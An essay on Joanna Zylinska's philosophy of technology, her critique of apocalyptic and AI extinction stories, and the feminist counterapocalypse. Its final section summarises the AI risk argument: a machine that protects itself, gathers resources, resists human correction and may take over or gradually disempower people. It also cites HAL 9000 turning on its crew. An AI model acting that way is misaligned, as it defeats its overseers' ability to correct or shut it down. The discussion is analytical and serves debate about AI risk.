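# Joanna Zylinska's feminist counterapocalypse and critique of AI extinction narratives

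## Joanna Zylinska's work and the ideas behind it

Joanna Zylinska is a media philosopher and artist at King's College London. She writes about how technology has shaped human beings and the stories people tell about the end of humanity. In *The End of Man* (2018), a book mainly about the climate and the state of the planet, she criticises stories in which humanity faces extinction and is saved by technology. In *AI Art* (2020), she extends the criticism to artificial intelligence. Her alternative, which she calls a feminist counterapocalypse, starts from people's shared vulnerability and their dependence on others.

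An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who count AI among these risks mostly worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, because humans might be unable to control or correct it. Zylinska's background is in media theory, continental philosophy and photography, and many of the people she criticises would not accept her view of what a human being is. She had worked out most of that view by 2014.

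### Career

Zylinska spent many years at Goldsmiths, University of London, as Professor of New Media and Communications and for a time co-headed the media department. In 2021 she moved to King's College London as Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice (*King's appoints new Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice*, 2021), a title she still holds. Her King's profile page, *Joanna Zylinska*, credits her with nine books and gives her main concern as "the constitution of the human as both a species and a historical subject". That is, she asks how humans came about as a species and how a particular idea of the human developed. With Feng Zhu, who works on digital games, she leads the Centre for the Ecologies of Attention and Perception at King's, where researchers study how digital technologies and social infrastructures shape attention and perception.

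Zylinska's art is mostly photographic. She told Pacovsky, in *In Conversation*, that she uses it to develop ideas "in a different mode", not to illustrate her philosophy. For the series *Topia daedala* (2014), she photographed from both sides of a window and superimposed the clouds outside on an arrangement of sculptural objects inside, to show how much construction goes into anything people call a landscape. In 2013, the University of Minnesota Press published her English translation of *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 treatise on science and the future of technology by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem.

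### Humans and their tools

Zylinska edited *The Cyborg Experiments* (2002), a collection of essays about the performance artists Orlan and Stelarc. Orlan underwent a series of cosmetic operations that drew on classic figures of female beauty. Stelarc, who wires his body to machines, had by then been declaring the body obsolete for about twenty years. The contributors ask, among other questions, whether people have always been cyborgs, part organism and part machine.

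In the closing chapter, "Prosthetics as Ethics", Zylinska treated an artificial limb or implant as a kind of guest. As Goodall summarises the idea in *Thinking the body aloud*, a 2003 review, taking a foreign thing into the body means negotiating with something other than oneself, and "otherwise complacent selves" learn that they were never self-sufficient. Zylinska's reading of Stelarc therefore differs from transhumanism, although his slogan sounds transhumanist. Transhumanism is the project of upgrading human beings by technical means, perhaps until they are no longer human.

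That reading belongs to critical posthumanism, which is easily confused with transhumanism because of its name. Transhumanists want to improve the self-contained human individual, while critical posthumanists doubt that such an individual ever existed. Zylinska told Pacovsky that critical posthumanism "doesn't involve an overcoming of the human towards some other species", whether android, cyborg or AI. She described the nonhuman as already within the human, and said that the Western concept of the human had been violent because it excluded whole races, genders and social groups. Herbrechter (2024) points out in *Originary Mediality or Posthumanism Without Technology* that the "post" in most posthumanisms links them more or less openly to futurism, whereas Zylinska looks mainly back to the stone age.

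It does so because of originary technicity, the thesis that humans came into being together with their tools. The thesis comes from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who built on the work of an older French philosopher, Gilbert Simondon. Simondon held that technical objects develop in ways that their makers' wishes do not fully explain. He called this process concretisation, in which the parts of a maturing design come to depend on one another and to do several jobs at once. *Disability and Prosthesis Beyond Utility and Function*, a paper on prosthetic technology, contrasts both philosophers' ideas with instrumentalism, the everyday view that a tool is an external aid.

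Stiegler extended Simondon's account of how tools develop to the make-up of the people who use them. Part of his argument builds on Martin Heidegger's claim that human beings inherit a past they did not live through themselves. According to *A Summary of Bernard Stiegler* (2020), Stiegler added that people can reach that past only through technical things, such as writing.

Genes do not carry what an animal learned during its life, so most of that learning dies with it. A worked flint preserves some of that learning, because someone who picks it up can see how the maker struck it and copy the method. Skill builds up outside the body this way, and each generation grows up surrounded by it. Stiegler calls this storage of experience in objects epiphylogenesis, and Roberts, in *Stiegler Reading Derrida*, describes it as the break with genetic evolution that also amounts to the "invention" of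 the human. But the hands and brains that made flints had themselves developed among flints, so on Stiegler's account neither humans nor tools came first.

Stiegler's thesis combines a historical claim, that making tools helped to shape human thinking, with a philosophical one, that being human consists in this dependence on tools. Archaeological evidence could not settle the second claim. Vaccari, who criticises Stiegler for a kind of technological determinism, summarises it as the view that technical supports such as language and inscriptions ground the distinctly human capacities to revisit the past and anticipate the future. Lewis, in *Of a mythical philosophical anthropology*, argues that Stiegler's account of human origins can only take the form of a myth. The myth in Stiegler's subtitle is the Greek one about Epimetheus, who handed out gifts to all the animals and had none left for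 humans, so they had to make do with fire and craft. Zylinska applies the thesis to stories of humans against machines, but neither claim bears on whether a particular new tool is safe.

In *Bioethics in the Age of New Media* (2009), Zylinska examined the definition of "human". Bioethicists argue about when life begins or which treatments to allow, but, according to a review of the book in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, they usually take that definition for granted. Zylinska's cases were a television makeover show in which surgeons remodel the contestants, the reduction of the body to genetic code, and art made from living material, including Eduardo Kac's fluorescent green rabbit. She proposed an ethics that treats humans, animals and machines as kin and does not rank them.

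Zylinska has kept returning to the cyborg question. She called her 2009 photographic series *We Have Always Been Digital*, and a 2021 interview with Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann is titled *We Have Always Been Artificially Intelligent*. In her 2024 essay *After AI Art*, she still describes humans as emerging together with the digital.

### Mediation

If people and tools developed together, it is odd to study media as a set of gadgets that act on people from outside. Zylinska and Sarah Kember, a colleague at Goldsmiths, argue this in *Life after New Media* (2012). They wanted to shift attention from media to mediation, which they define as "a complex and hybrid process" that is economic, social, cultural, psychological and technical at once. Mediation in their sense does more than carry a film from a producer to a viewer, because neither is fully formed beforehand.

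Toffoletti, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, starts from the familiar worry about smartphones at the dinner table. Someone following Kember and Zylinska's approach would ask how the family's habits, the device and the business of the company that sells it take shape together. The usual question, what the phone does to the family, treats the two as separate and already finished. Kember and Zylinska apply the same approach to smart homes, face transplants and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They also apply it to biology, arguing that once a company can send customers their genetic profile on a disc, life itself has become a medium that can be copied and patented like any other.

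Toffoletti also picks out a point that matters more for Zylinska's later work. Summarizing Kember and Zylinska, she writes that people tend to tell one of two stories about technology, either that it advances the human race or that it heralds the race's demise. Kember and Zylinska rejected that choice in 2012, in work that was not about AI.

It is hard to hold anyone responsible for a process that includes everything. Kember and Zylinska address this with the idea of a cut. They borrow the philosopher Henri Bergson's picture of reality as a continuous flow, and say that people cut into it whenever they mark off an object or make a decision. A photograph is a simple example, since it stops time and frames a piece of it. They also take from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad the idea that cuts "cut both ways", meaning that making a cut also changes whoever makes it. The ethical task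 is therefore to take responsibility for one's cuts and make them well.

Ruiz (2013), in a review of *Life After New Media*, found the argument forceful but too tied to the present. Most of the examples are recent and fairly conventional media, and Ruiz wished that the authors had traced plastic surgery back to its beginnings in the First World War. The objection is fair, because showing that humans have always been mediated requires old examples. Zylinska supplied much older ones in *Nonhuman Photography* (2017), where she treats fossil imprints as an early form of photography. The book studies photographs that are not of, by or for humans, such as satellite pictures and the face images that automated security systems use to decide whom to admit.

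*The Future of Media* (2022), which Zylinska edited and staff of her old department at Goldsmiths wrote together, applies the same approach to the future. It treats what may become of journalism, television, virtual reality and social media as a question about labour, diversity and activism as much as about devices.

### Minimal ethics

Extinction becomes central to Zylinska's work in *Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene* (2014). The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has irreversibly changed the Earth. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen suggested it in 2000 for an epoch to follow the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago. In 2014 not all geologists had adopted the term, and those who favoured it disagreed about when the epoch began. Some chose the first farming, about 8,000 years ago, while others chose the Industrial Revolution or the past fifty years of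 heavy consumption. Zylinska's use of the term doesn't depend on the date, because she treats it as "an ethical pointer rather than as a scientific descriptor", a name for what humans owe to the planet and to clear thinking about it.

She opens with Stephen Emmott, a Microsoft scientist who had written in *Ten Billion* that population growth was driving a planetary emergency. Emmott thought that no technical or behavioural remedy was likely to work, and said he would advise his son to buy a gun. Zylinska finds this kind of talk "both defeatist and narcissistic", and remarks that people have told stories of apocalypse for as long as they have told stories. She then quotes an objection from the philosopher John Gray's review of Emmott: "The planet does not care about the stories that humans tell themselves". She replies that humans do care about them, and that stories can, within limits, bring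 things about as well as describe them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Emmott's forecast, because a story about doom may be bad for the people who hear it and still be accurate.

Zylinska accepts, without sentimentality, that humans are one accidental product of evolution among others and that something else will in time take their place. Here she draws on Lem, who compared biological with technical evolution in *Summa Technologiae* and thought both were poor designers. He saw evolution as short-sighted, miserly and chaotic, a lottery that very often has no top prize. People who work on existential risk typically reason from the value of the long future that humanity stands to lose, whereas Zylinska reasons from what humans owe to others while they are around.

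Zylinska takes that obligation from Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher who held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. For Levinas, another person makes a demand on me before I have worked out who or what they are. Zylinska objects that he limited this demand to humans, and she extends it to animals, microbes, machines and the climate. She had already criticised Peter Singer and other moral philosophers for granting rights to nonhumans based on their likeness to people, because this keeps humans as the standard, and she does not use that method here.

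Her own argument, set out in twenty-one theses at the end of the book, runs roughly as follows. Everything that exists, humans included, is a temporary arrangement of matter. Because other things exist and affect them, humans cannot avoid responding. They can refuse responsibility, but only after they have already responded in some way. A response becomes ethical when people give an account of it and try to make better cuts into the world around them. As far as Zylinska can tell, only humans do this, through philosophy, storytelling and art. She calls this human singularity, as opposed to supremacy. Some violence is unavoidable in any relation, so the aim is to reduce it.

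Zylinska calls her ethics minimal because it is non-systemic, meaning it does not belong to a larger theory, and non-normative, meaning it neither rests on fixed values nor prescribes any. Its one assumption is that people have a responsibility to engage with life. She concedes that some readers will find a non-normative ethics contradictory, and it is not clear that she escapes the problem, since "minimise violence" looks very much like a norm. The theory also offers little help when obligations conflict, such as those to people who need a dam and to the river it would submerge, and she says outright that she will not arbitrate between rival moral codes.

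In the closing theses, Zylinska leaves humans to work out what counts as good through politics. She was more explicit in 2023, in an interview published as *Talking to Joanna Zylinska*, where she said that an ethics that tells people how to live soon turns into moralism or control, and that it needs "a political supplement" to deal with competing demands and unequal power. This position is coherent, but it means that anyone who wants to know what to do about a given danger has to look outside the ethics for an answer.

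Zylinska calls the style of thinking she wants "a post-masculinist rationality". She adapts the phrase from the theorist Darin Barney, who contrasted the courage to face what one cannot control with the bravado of men who try to control everything. She insists that this rationality is still a form of reason, but more speculative and more aware of the thinker's own position. She sets it against "easy solutionism", the habit of treating a planetary crisis as a problem with a quick fix.

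## What "The End of Man" says about apocalypse, escape and rescue by technology

Zylinska wrote *The End of Man*, which is 69 pages in print, in 2017, after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election. It has less philosophy than *Minimal Ethics* and looks at how old philosophical and religious ideas turn up in journalism, popular science, technology companies' presentations and politics. She says she wants to break an "apocalypse habit", a phrase she takes from the theologian Catherine Keller. People with this habit treat every crisis as the last act of a story.

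Zylinska wants to know what people fear and wish for when they announce the end of humanity, and her evidence is mostly how they word it. She doesn't ask how likely climate change, a virus or AI is to kill everyone, and her method couldn't show this.

AI has a small part in the book, more often as a hoped-for rescue than as a threat. Zylinska (2018) links AI to environmental crisis more firmly in *The End of Man, One More Time*, a post for her publisher's blog. She suggests that the return of robots to cinema and television at the time, along with Silicon Valley's renewed interest in AI, was a response to climate change and the loss of species. She adds that the response need not be direct or acknowledged, which makes the suggestion hard to test. She also gives "AI" a second meaning, the "Anthropocene imperative", which is the call to respond to the planetary crisis while there is time.

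### From Revelation to a redeemed "Man"

Zylinska draws her account of the plot's origins from Wojciech Załuski, a conservative Catholic philosopher from Poland. In his account, people in the earliest religions felt part of nature, and saw a death as a small disturbance in a life that carried on. As they came to see themselves as separate individuals, they understood that they and everything they loved would end, and could not accept it. Christianity then promised eternal life. Załuski regards this sequence as humanity growing up. Zylinska disagrees, but she thinks secular writers on the Anthropocene still follow it.

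Zylinska's main text is the Book of Revelation. When the sixth seal breaks, the sun turns black, the stars fall and every island moves out of its place, while rich and poor hide together among the rocks. The New Jerusalem comes later, with its river of life and tree of life. Zylinska matches the disasters to present-day ones, in which smoke from fossil fuels blackens the sun, mining makes land collapse, and the sea rises over the Maldives and the Solomon Islands. The matches are loose, and a determined reader could find similar ones for almost any large catastrophe. She emphasizes the happy ending more, arguing that many scientists and popular writers also expect salvation from "a secularized yet godlike elsewhere", either another planet or an upgraded body.

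In the stories Zylinska collects, "Man" with a capital letter damages the planet, suffers for it, is saved, and ends up in charge again. Zylinska thinks people have always pictured this supposedly universal figure as white, Christian and male, and as separate from women, animals and microbes.

One chapter title, "Men Repair the World for Me", adapts the title of Rebecca Solnit's essay about a man at a party who insisted on telling her about a very important book that turned out to be her own. When the scientific working group on the Anthropocene first met, in 2014, only one of its 29 listed members was a woman. Zylinska reports this but says that the number of women matters less to her than how the story of the Anthropocene is told. She would rather, for example, quote Barack Obama than Sarah Palin on healthcare. She criticizes what she calls masculinist solutionism, a way of writing, open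 to women as well as men, that treats planetary crises as engineering problems for heroic, separate individuals to fix.

### The upgraded human

Zylinska calls the first way out "Project Man 2.0". Mark Lynas, a journalist who once destroyed genetically modified crops as an environmental activist, had come to support nuclear power and deliberate management of the planet. He opens *The God Species* with the geneticist Craig Venter, whose laboratory made a synthetic genome in 2010, and tells the story in the style of Genesis, with Man saying "Let there be life". Zylinska points out that Venter's team put the genome into an existing bacterial cell after removing the cell's own DNA, so they had not made life from scratch.

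The correction is fair, but little in Lynas's programme depends on it. Zylinska calls his turn to science-backed management "blandly unproblematic". She objects that he refuses to consider limits on economic growth, and that his talk of Man against Nature hides how unequally people bear the harms of human intervention. She does not argue that nuclear plants would fail to cut emissions, and she could have made her political objections without discussing Genesis.

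Yuval Noah Harari is a harder case for Zylinska. In *Homo Deus* (2016) he writes that the prosperous parts of the world have largely brought famine, plague and war under control, leaving the body as the remaining barrier. He cites investors and inventors, among them Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, who treat death as a technical problem, and concludes that "equality is out—immortality is in". Zylinska grants that Harari is mostly describing these people, sometimes ironically, and that he calls predictions a century ahead a waste of time. But she objects that he still treats the human being as a discrete unit that develops on its own, when humans have always been entangled with other species, tools and political arrangements. Her objection follows from the thesis of originary technicity, and a reader who doesn't accept that thesis has little reason to fault Harari here.

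Kurzweil comes up again as the theorist of the singularity, the moment when a superintelligence merges with the human mind or takes it over. Zylinska mentions the singularity in only part of a sentence, grouping it with space travel as another dream of a mind freed from its body. She does not discuss whether such a superintelligence is possible or what it might do.

### Mars

Moving to another planet is the fallback if the upgrade fails or takes too long. In September 2016, Elon Musk told the International Astronautical Congress in Guadalajara, Mexico, that humanity could either stay on Earth and eventually die out or become "a multi-planetary species". As Zylinska reports the speech, he wanted a self-sustaining colony of a million people on Mars within forty to a hundred years, starting in 2022, though no settlers left that year. He warned that the first travellers must be prepared to die,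 and the crowd responded to the speech with wild enthusiasm. Zylinska makes fun of his animations of rockets piercing a soft pink atmosphere.

That same month, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in the *Guardian* that the human race had no future unless it went to space, since a nuclear war or an engineered virus might wipe out life on Earth. Zylinska answers with Hélène Mialet's study *Hawking Incorporated*. Mialet studied the computer, speech synthesiser, nurses and graduate assistants that enabled Hawking to be "the genius we all know". In her view, other great scientists also relied on wives, secretaries, cleaners and laboratories, and Hawking's disability only made this reliance easier to see.

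Dependence is a better argument against the Mars plan than the jokes about rockets. Settlers would need machinery and other people just to breathe, so anyone who hopes to find independence there is mistaken. But this doesn't answer Hawking's reason for going, because a colony that depended on machines could still outlive a plague on Earth. Zylinska doesn't discuss whether a colony could really survive that way, or whether the money would save more people if spent on Earth.

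Zylinska has since become blunter about the technology billionaires' motives. In *Interview with Benedetta Milani* (2026), she describes their projects as attempts "to save themselves alone" by people who refuse to admit they are as vulnerable as everyone else.

### Withdrawal behind walls

The last form of escape is withdrawal from the outside world. In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem imagined a civilisation that receives more information from nature than it can handle and is about to lose control of itself. It may respond by building "a world within a world", an artificial reality closed off from nature, which postpones the collapse. Lem called this encystment, after the way some organisms seal themselves in a shell. Zylinska applies the word to border walls, travel bans and Brexit. In these cases, the overload is supposed to come from people, above all migrants and refugees, and those inside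 the shell are protecting the "White Man" from people unlike him.

Zylinska connects this with the Anthropocene through the critic Nicholas Mirzoeff, who regards the new epoch as evidence of colonialism and racism. She asks whether the idea of the Anthropocene, with its talk of human extinction, might also have fed white supremacy by giving anxious white men a larger story for their own decline, a possibility she calls "even more scandalous". In support, she cites an *Observer* article by Sanjiv Bhattacharya about the American far right, whose members spoke of the "looming extinction of the white race". Bhattacharya summed up their view by saying that white people were melting away like the icecaps.

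The evidence linking right-wing populism to the Anthropocene is thin. The comparison with the icecaps is the journalist's, and his interviewees don't mention the climate in anything Zylinska quotes. Her examples also suggest a different history, since they include the growth of Austria's Freedom Party after 1986 and of the Canadian new right after 1987, well before Crutzen proposed the word "Anthropocene" in 2000. She also offers a more ordinary explanation that doesn't depend on the Anthropocene. It comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that once the main parties agree on economics, voters have nothing left to fight over and demagogues can use their frustration. Leaving the planet and shutting others out are still similar reactions to danger, because both save some people by abandoning others.

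Zylinska doesn't want to be read as attacking men. She notes that suicide is the leading cause of death among British men under 45. She also criticises the journalist Hanna Rosin, whose *The End of Men* attributed men's decline to women being better suited to a service economy. In Zylinska's view, Rosin treats political decisions about what work is worth as if they were natural selection. Zylinska's counterapocalypse is also meant for men who have lost their jobs and standing.

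### Bostrom's simulation argument

Late in the book, Zylinska comes to an escape that requires no travel. Some people in Silicon Valley, including Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had taken an interest in the idea that the world is already a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the argument for it in 2003. He concluded that at least one of three things is true:

1. The human species is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage.
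2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own evolutionary history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

"Posthuman" here means technologically mature, with enormous computing power, and is unrelated to critical posthumanism. The argument compares the numbers of simulated and real people. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, and N the average number of simulated histories that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of all such people who are simulated is fN / (fN + 1). If one civilisation in a thousand reaches that stage and each runs a million simulations, fN is 1,000 and about 99.9 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated. The share stays low only if f is tiny, which is the first option, or N is tiny, which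 is the second.

Zylinska calls this opening statement a "credo", which is unfair to a claim of the form "one of these three". She does acknowledge that Bostrom never says the third option is the true one. Her serious objection is to the premise of substrate-independence, which she describes as the conviction that life is a set of computational processes that any medium could carry out. Critical posthumanists see life as a process across a whole organism, or several organisms, in a particular setting. They can accept that computation happens in many materials, and even that life might one day not be based on carbon, but they deny that anyone could take life out of a body, like a soul, and put it somewhere else unchanged.

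Bostrom's premise is about minds, though, and it claims less than Zylinska attributes to him. It requires only that a computer running the right processes would have experiences of its own, not that an existing mind could be moved into a computer. Her objection therefore applies more directly to uploading, the plan to copy a living person into a machine. It can be adapted to Bostrom's premise by saying that no experience occurs without a living body, and many philosophers would defend something like that.

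If they are right, no simulation, however detailed, has anybody in it, and the third conclusion no longer follows. Humanity could survive and run a billion simulations, and all three of Bostrom's options would be false. But the chance of extinction would not change. The first option concerns whether a species lasts long enough to reach a certain stage, and a war or a pandemic could prevent that whatever minds are made of. Anyone who inferred a high chance of extinction from the three-way choice would lose that argument, but would have no reason to worry less about engineered viruses.

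Zylinska's other criticism is political. Bostrom compares the people running a simulation to gods, who answer to more powerful gods at deeper levels. Zylinska sees this as today's economic order projected onto the universe. She says the rich can enjoy the idea because it promises that everything will change while they stay in charge. This might explain why billionaires like the argument, but it doesn't affect the argument's count of simulated and non-simulated people.

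### The feminist counterapocalypse

Zylinska's alternative takes its name from Keller, who proposed a "counter-apocalypse" that is openly apocalyptic and imitates the solemn tone of the original to interrupt it. The book's title, for example, sounds like a prophecy of extinction but refers to the end of the White Christian Man "as the key subject of history". Zylinska later told the writer Leslie Carol Roberts, in The Believer's *Eco-Thoughts*, that she was not predicting "or even desiring" the extinction of all white men.

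Zylinska draws on Barad and Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, for the idea that relations come before the things they relate. Separate individuals appear only when people make the kind of cut that Zylinska and Kember described in 2012.

The main example comes from the anthropologist Anna Lowenhaupt Tsing, whose *The Mushroom at the End of the World* is about the matsutake, an expensive delicacy in Japan. The mushroom grows mainly in woodland that people have disturbed, according to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *The World is Ending*. Many of the pickers Tsing met in the forests of Oregon were immigrants from Cambodia and Laos, and others were white Americans who had left or lost regular jobs. All of them lived with precarity, which Tsing defines as "life without the promise of stability". Tsing proposes that precarity, which economists and politicians usually treat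 as an exception, is now the normal condition for forests as well as workers, and that every species stays alive by collaborating with others that change it in the process.

Zylinska wants to derive a responsibility from this condition. If other people and other species made me what I am before I had any say in it, I can't treat my dealings with them as optional. Dependence alone doesn't establish this responsibility, since a tapeworm depends on its host and owes it nothing. Zylinska takes the missing step from Levinas and from Judith Butler, who developed his ethics with refugees, war victims and supposed enemies of the state in mind. For Butler, the sight of another person's exposed life is already an accusation, because it requires me to justify my own comfort. Neither Butler nor Zylinska offers a proof of this to a reader who doesn't feel accused. Butler adds that everyone is precarious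 but that politics makes some people far more so than others.

The philosopher Isabelle Stengers counters a cosy view of the Earth by describing Gaia as a set of interacting systems, such as the atmosphere and the oceans, that are indifferent to human plans and may intrude on them violently. Tsing also says that anyone who includes pests and diseases among the other beings must give up on harmony and aim for "good-enough" worlds.

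Zylinska asks people to stop expecting rescue and endless progress, to admit how much they rely on others, and to take responsibility for the lines they draw between what counts and what doesn't. She doesn't ask them to reject technology or pretend to think like a bat or a jellyfish. She ends by asking what kinds of coexistence people want to create once unbridled progress is no longer an option.

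Zylinska says very little about how to answer it. She notes that being open to others doesn't mean passively accepting cancer cells, but she gives no rule for telling which intruders to fight. She also doesn't say who should decide, or what a government should do about emissions. Members of a Mexican study group, the Grupo de Estudios sobre lo Inconsciente, raised some of these issues with her in July 2024, in a conversation published as *El fin del hombre. Un contrapocalipsis feminista. Una conversación con Joanna Zylinska* (2025). Axel Rivera asked how her ethics could affect politics. Zylinska replied that real change happens in politics, above all in public policy. She did not believe in offering the world a list of principles, and joked that only a few graduate students and a study group would be interested, which concedes that her ethics has little direct effect on politics. Rivera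 also observed that Mouffe and her co-author Ernesto Laclau, on whom Zylinska draws, defend populism as a way of doing politics, more than as a policy of the left or the right. He added that "the people" rising up to remake the world is itself a masculinist story of rescue. Zylinska largely agreed, though she called the populism that Laclau and Mouffe favour a socialist one.

### Whether the shape of a story bears on its truth

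Zylinska's readings don't show that any particular warning is false. A forecast can resemble scripture and still be correct. A large enough volcanic eruption would darken the sun, as St John described, and a man who boasts about saving the world may have noticed a real danger to it.

She could reply that she never set out to show that. In her conversation with The Believer, she says that challenging apocalyptic stories is not denying climate change. She objects to the prophets' paternal tone and to the techno-fixes and "Great Ideas" many of them sell. She also objects to their "we", because many peoples have already gone through extinction, by environmental or political means, and a story in which the end is still to come for "us all" leaves them out. This last point is the strongest, because it concerns facts and has consequences. By the usual definition, the destruction of a whole people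 is not an existential risk if humanity's long-term prospects survive it. A reader may accept that definition and still ask why "existential" should not also cover the destruction of a people.

This reply raises a problem, however, because Zylinska believes the climate scientists even though, by her own account, the story of the Anthropocene is as apocalyptic as any and men have told most of it. Something other than tone must be persuading her, presumably the measurements. If so, the evidence behind warnings of other catastrophes deserves examination too.

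In the Milani interview, Zylinska says that talk of apocalypse has lately given way to talk of "collapse", which sounds more sober but treats the future as equally fixed. This describes some writers well, but it is less accurate for people who put the chance of disaster at one in ten and argue about how to lower it, since that assumes the future is open.

Scholars who discuss the book are mostly sympathetic to it. Méndez Cota (2022), in *Feminismo del fin*, the prologue to the Spanish edition, traces the counterapocalypse back to Zylinska's early work on the "feminine sublime". In the modern tradition of the sublime, a person masters their fear of something overwhelming and feels larger for it, whereas the feminine sublime means staying open to what is strange. Méndez Cota also belongs to the Grupo de Estudios sobre lo Inconsciente, a study group that questioned Zylinska in 2024. Another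 member, the anthropologist Rodrigo Parrini, had worked with queer people on Mexico's border with Guatemala who complained in 2012 that there were "no more men". He told Zylinska and the group that he first took this as a remark about desire, but after reading the book he also took it to refer to the disappearance of "Man" with a capital M. He added that nobody at that border talks about the Anthropocene, though they live with its effects.

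No review in an English-language journal has come to light, and no answer from an existential-risk researcher, though one may well exist.

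## Zylinska's case against AI extinction stories

In *AI Art* (2020), Zylinska moves from stories about the planet to stories about machines. Most of the book is about art, but the first three chapters deal with the AI debate. The people she disagrees with there include Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how machines might go quickly from matching human intelligence to far exceeding it, which he calls "probably the last challenge we will ever face". Another is the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) and helped found the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI and other powerful technologies. Her objections are independent of one another, and some are much stronger than others.

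### "Them" against "us"

Zylinska starts with popular stories in which machines either attack people or rescue them. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on its crew, and an episode of *Black Mirror* has a killer robot dog. She argues that both the horror stories and the rescue stories picture the human being as a "self-enclosed non-technological entity", locked in an eternal battle with technology. If originary technicity is right, and humans came into being together with their tools, then humans have never been like this.

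This describes the films well, but Zylinska also counts Bostrom's forecast among the "hubristic narratives about human futures", and his argument works differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual version in steps. People can't say exactly what they want, so the goal they give a machine will differ from what they meant. Whatever the goal is, a capable machine has reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep the goal unchanged, because otherwise it is less likely to succeed. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A machine that can improve its own design might quickly become far more capable. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists, and it succeeds if it plans better than they do.

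Critics can dispute every step of the argument, but no step depends on humans existing apart from their tools. The argument requires only that a machine's goals conflict with those of some people. Zylinska's view allows for this, since she told Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann that recognising how entangled humans are with technology doesn't abolish the difference between humans and machines.

Entanglement with technology does not protect people from its dangers either. In the same interview, Zylinska linked Covid-19 to the aeroplane and called the virus "a very real threat" to people's existence. People had lived with air travel for about a century by then, but this did not make the pandemic milder. In *After AI Art*, she writes that AI may change people creatively but that there are "no guarantees" against a destructive outcome. Originary technicity therefore redescribes the danger as trouble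 within a relationship instead of an invasion, without making it any smaller.

The redescription is still useful, in a way that partly supports the people Zylinska criticises. In 2016 the technology executive Eric Schmidt asked whether humans wouldn't simply notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. But creatures who have always lived through their tools can't easily turn them off. Some risk researchers now worry about this dependence. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) describes both a sudden takeover by a rogue AI and a "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over so much control of society that they can't take it back.

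Blake Richards and colleagues, whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argue that a superintelligence would preserve humans because it would need them for its energy and chips, much as humans need the plants that make oxygen. Of all the arguments for safety in this debate, theirs draws most on the idea of entanglement. The argument holds only while the machine needs people, and Swoboda and colleagues expect a superintelligence to find other ways to get what it needs.

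### Whose goals

Tegmark hopes for "beneficial AI" whose goals match those of humans, a property AI researchers call alignment. Zylinska replies that humans have never managed to align their goals with one another, even on the value of human life, and have built political systems that treat some lives as worth more than others. She says this "seems to escape many of the well-meaning AI thinkers".

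The artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes much the same complaint about the AI world as Zylinska, but in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) he notes that Tegmark admits human goals aren't universally aligned and wants a wider conversation about ethics for that reason. Grba objects that Tegmark then avoids present inequalities of power. Zylinska is also hard on Tegmark when she says he believes engineers will have found a solution by the time AI reaches human level across the board. By her own account, his institute made AI-safety research its first major goal, which would be odd for people who expected a solution anyway.

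Choosing whose goals a machine should serve is a political problem, but even if the whole world agreed on the choice, getting the machine to serve those goals would remain an engineering problem. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. He had nobody to disagree with, but what he asked for still wasn't what he wanted.

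Zylinska discusses Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require his fictional robots to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect themselves, in that order of priority. She calls the rules "mechanical, reductive and naively humanist" and thinks they would fail in real life. Asimov had to write self-protection into his robots, but Bostrom expects a capable machine to protect itself without being told to, because it can't finish a task once somebody has switched it off, and agreement about values would not prevent that.

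If the engineers succeed, however, Zylinska's question becomes more urgent, because a machine that reliably does what its owner intends gives the owner power over everyone else. "Beneficial" may then mean beneficial to whoever controls the machine. She also objects to the "strangely unified 'we'" in talk of AI extinction, which casts all of humanity as both culprit and victim. She is right that not all of humanity is responsible, since a handful of companies build the most powerful systems, but everyone would be a victim if a machine caused human extinction.

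Disagreement among humans can also add to the danger. Zylinska quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking and wrote in 1965 that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine". In a 1998 note about himself, written in the third person, Good wanted to replace "survival" with "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines, and added that "we are lemmings". Zylinska presents the note as an example of apocalyptic thinking, but Good's reason for despair is close to her own point that humans don't share goals.

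### AI research as a displacement activity

Zylinska says that AI research looks like a displacement activity, which in the study of animal behaviour is something irrelevant that an animal does when it is torn between two urges, as when a bird preens in the middle of a fight. For her, the urgent matter is the climate, and she calls responding to it the Anthropocene imperative. In her view, many AI researchers and investors treat extinction as a technical problem and hope to reverse it with AI, "to Make Man Great again". Meanwhile, she points out, rising seas threaten the headquarters of Facebook and Google. She admits that the comparison may seem disingenuous, and says she is not accusing AI researchers of denying climate change.

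Zylinska's main evidence is Tegmark's account of the Future of Life Institute's founding meeting in 2014. Attendees agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention, but that "our first major goal should be to help make AI-safety research mainstream". Tegmark explained that climate change "might wreak havoc in fifty to two hundred years", whereas many experts expected AI to have a greater impact within decades, and perhaps to provide technology for dealing with the climate. Zylinska answers that climate change was already affecting life on Earth, and concludes that AI researchers find it more fun to go on "playing their computer game(s)".

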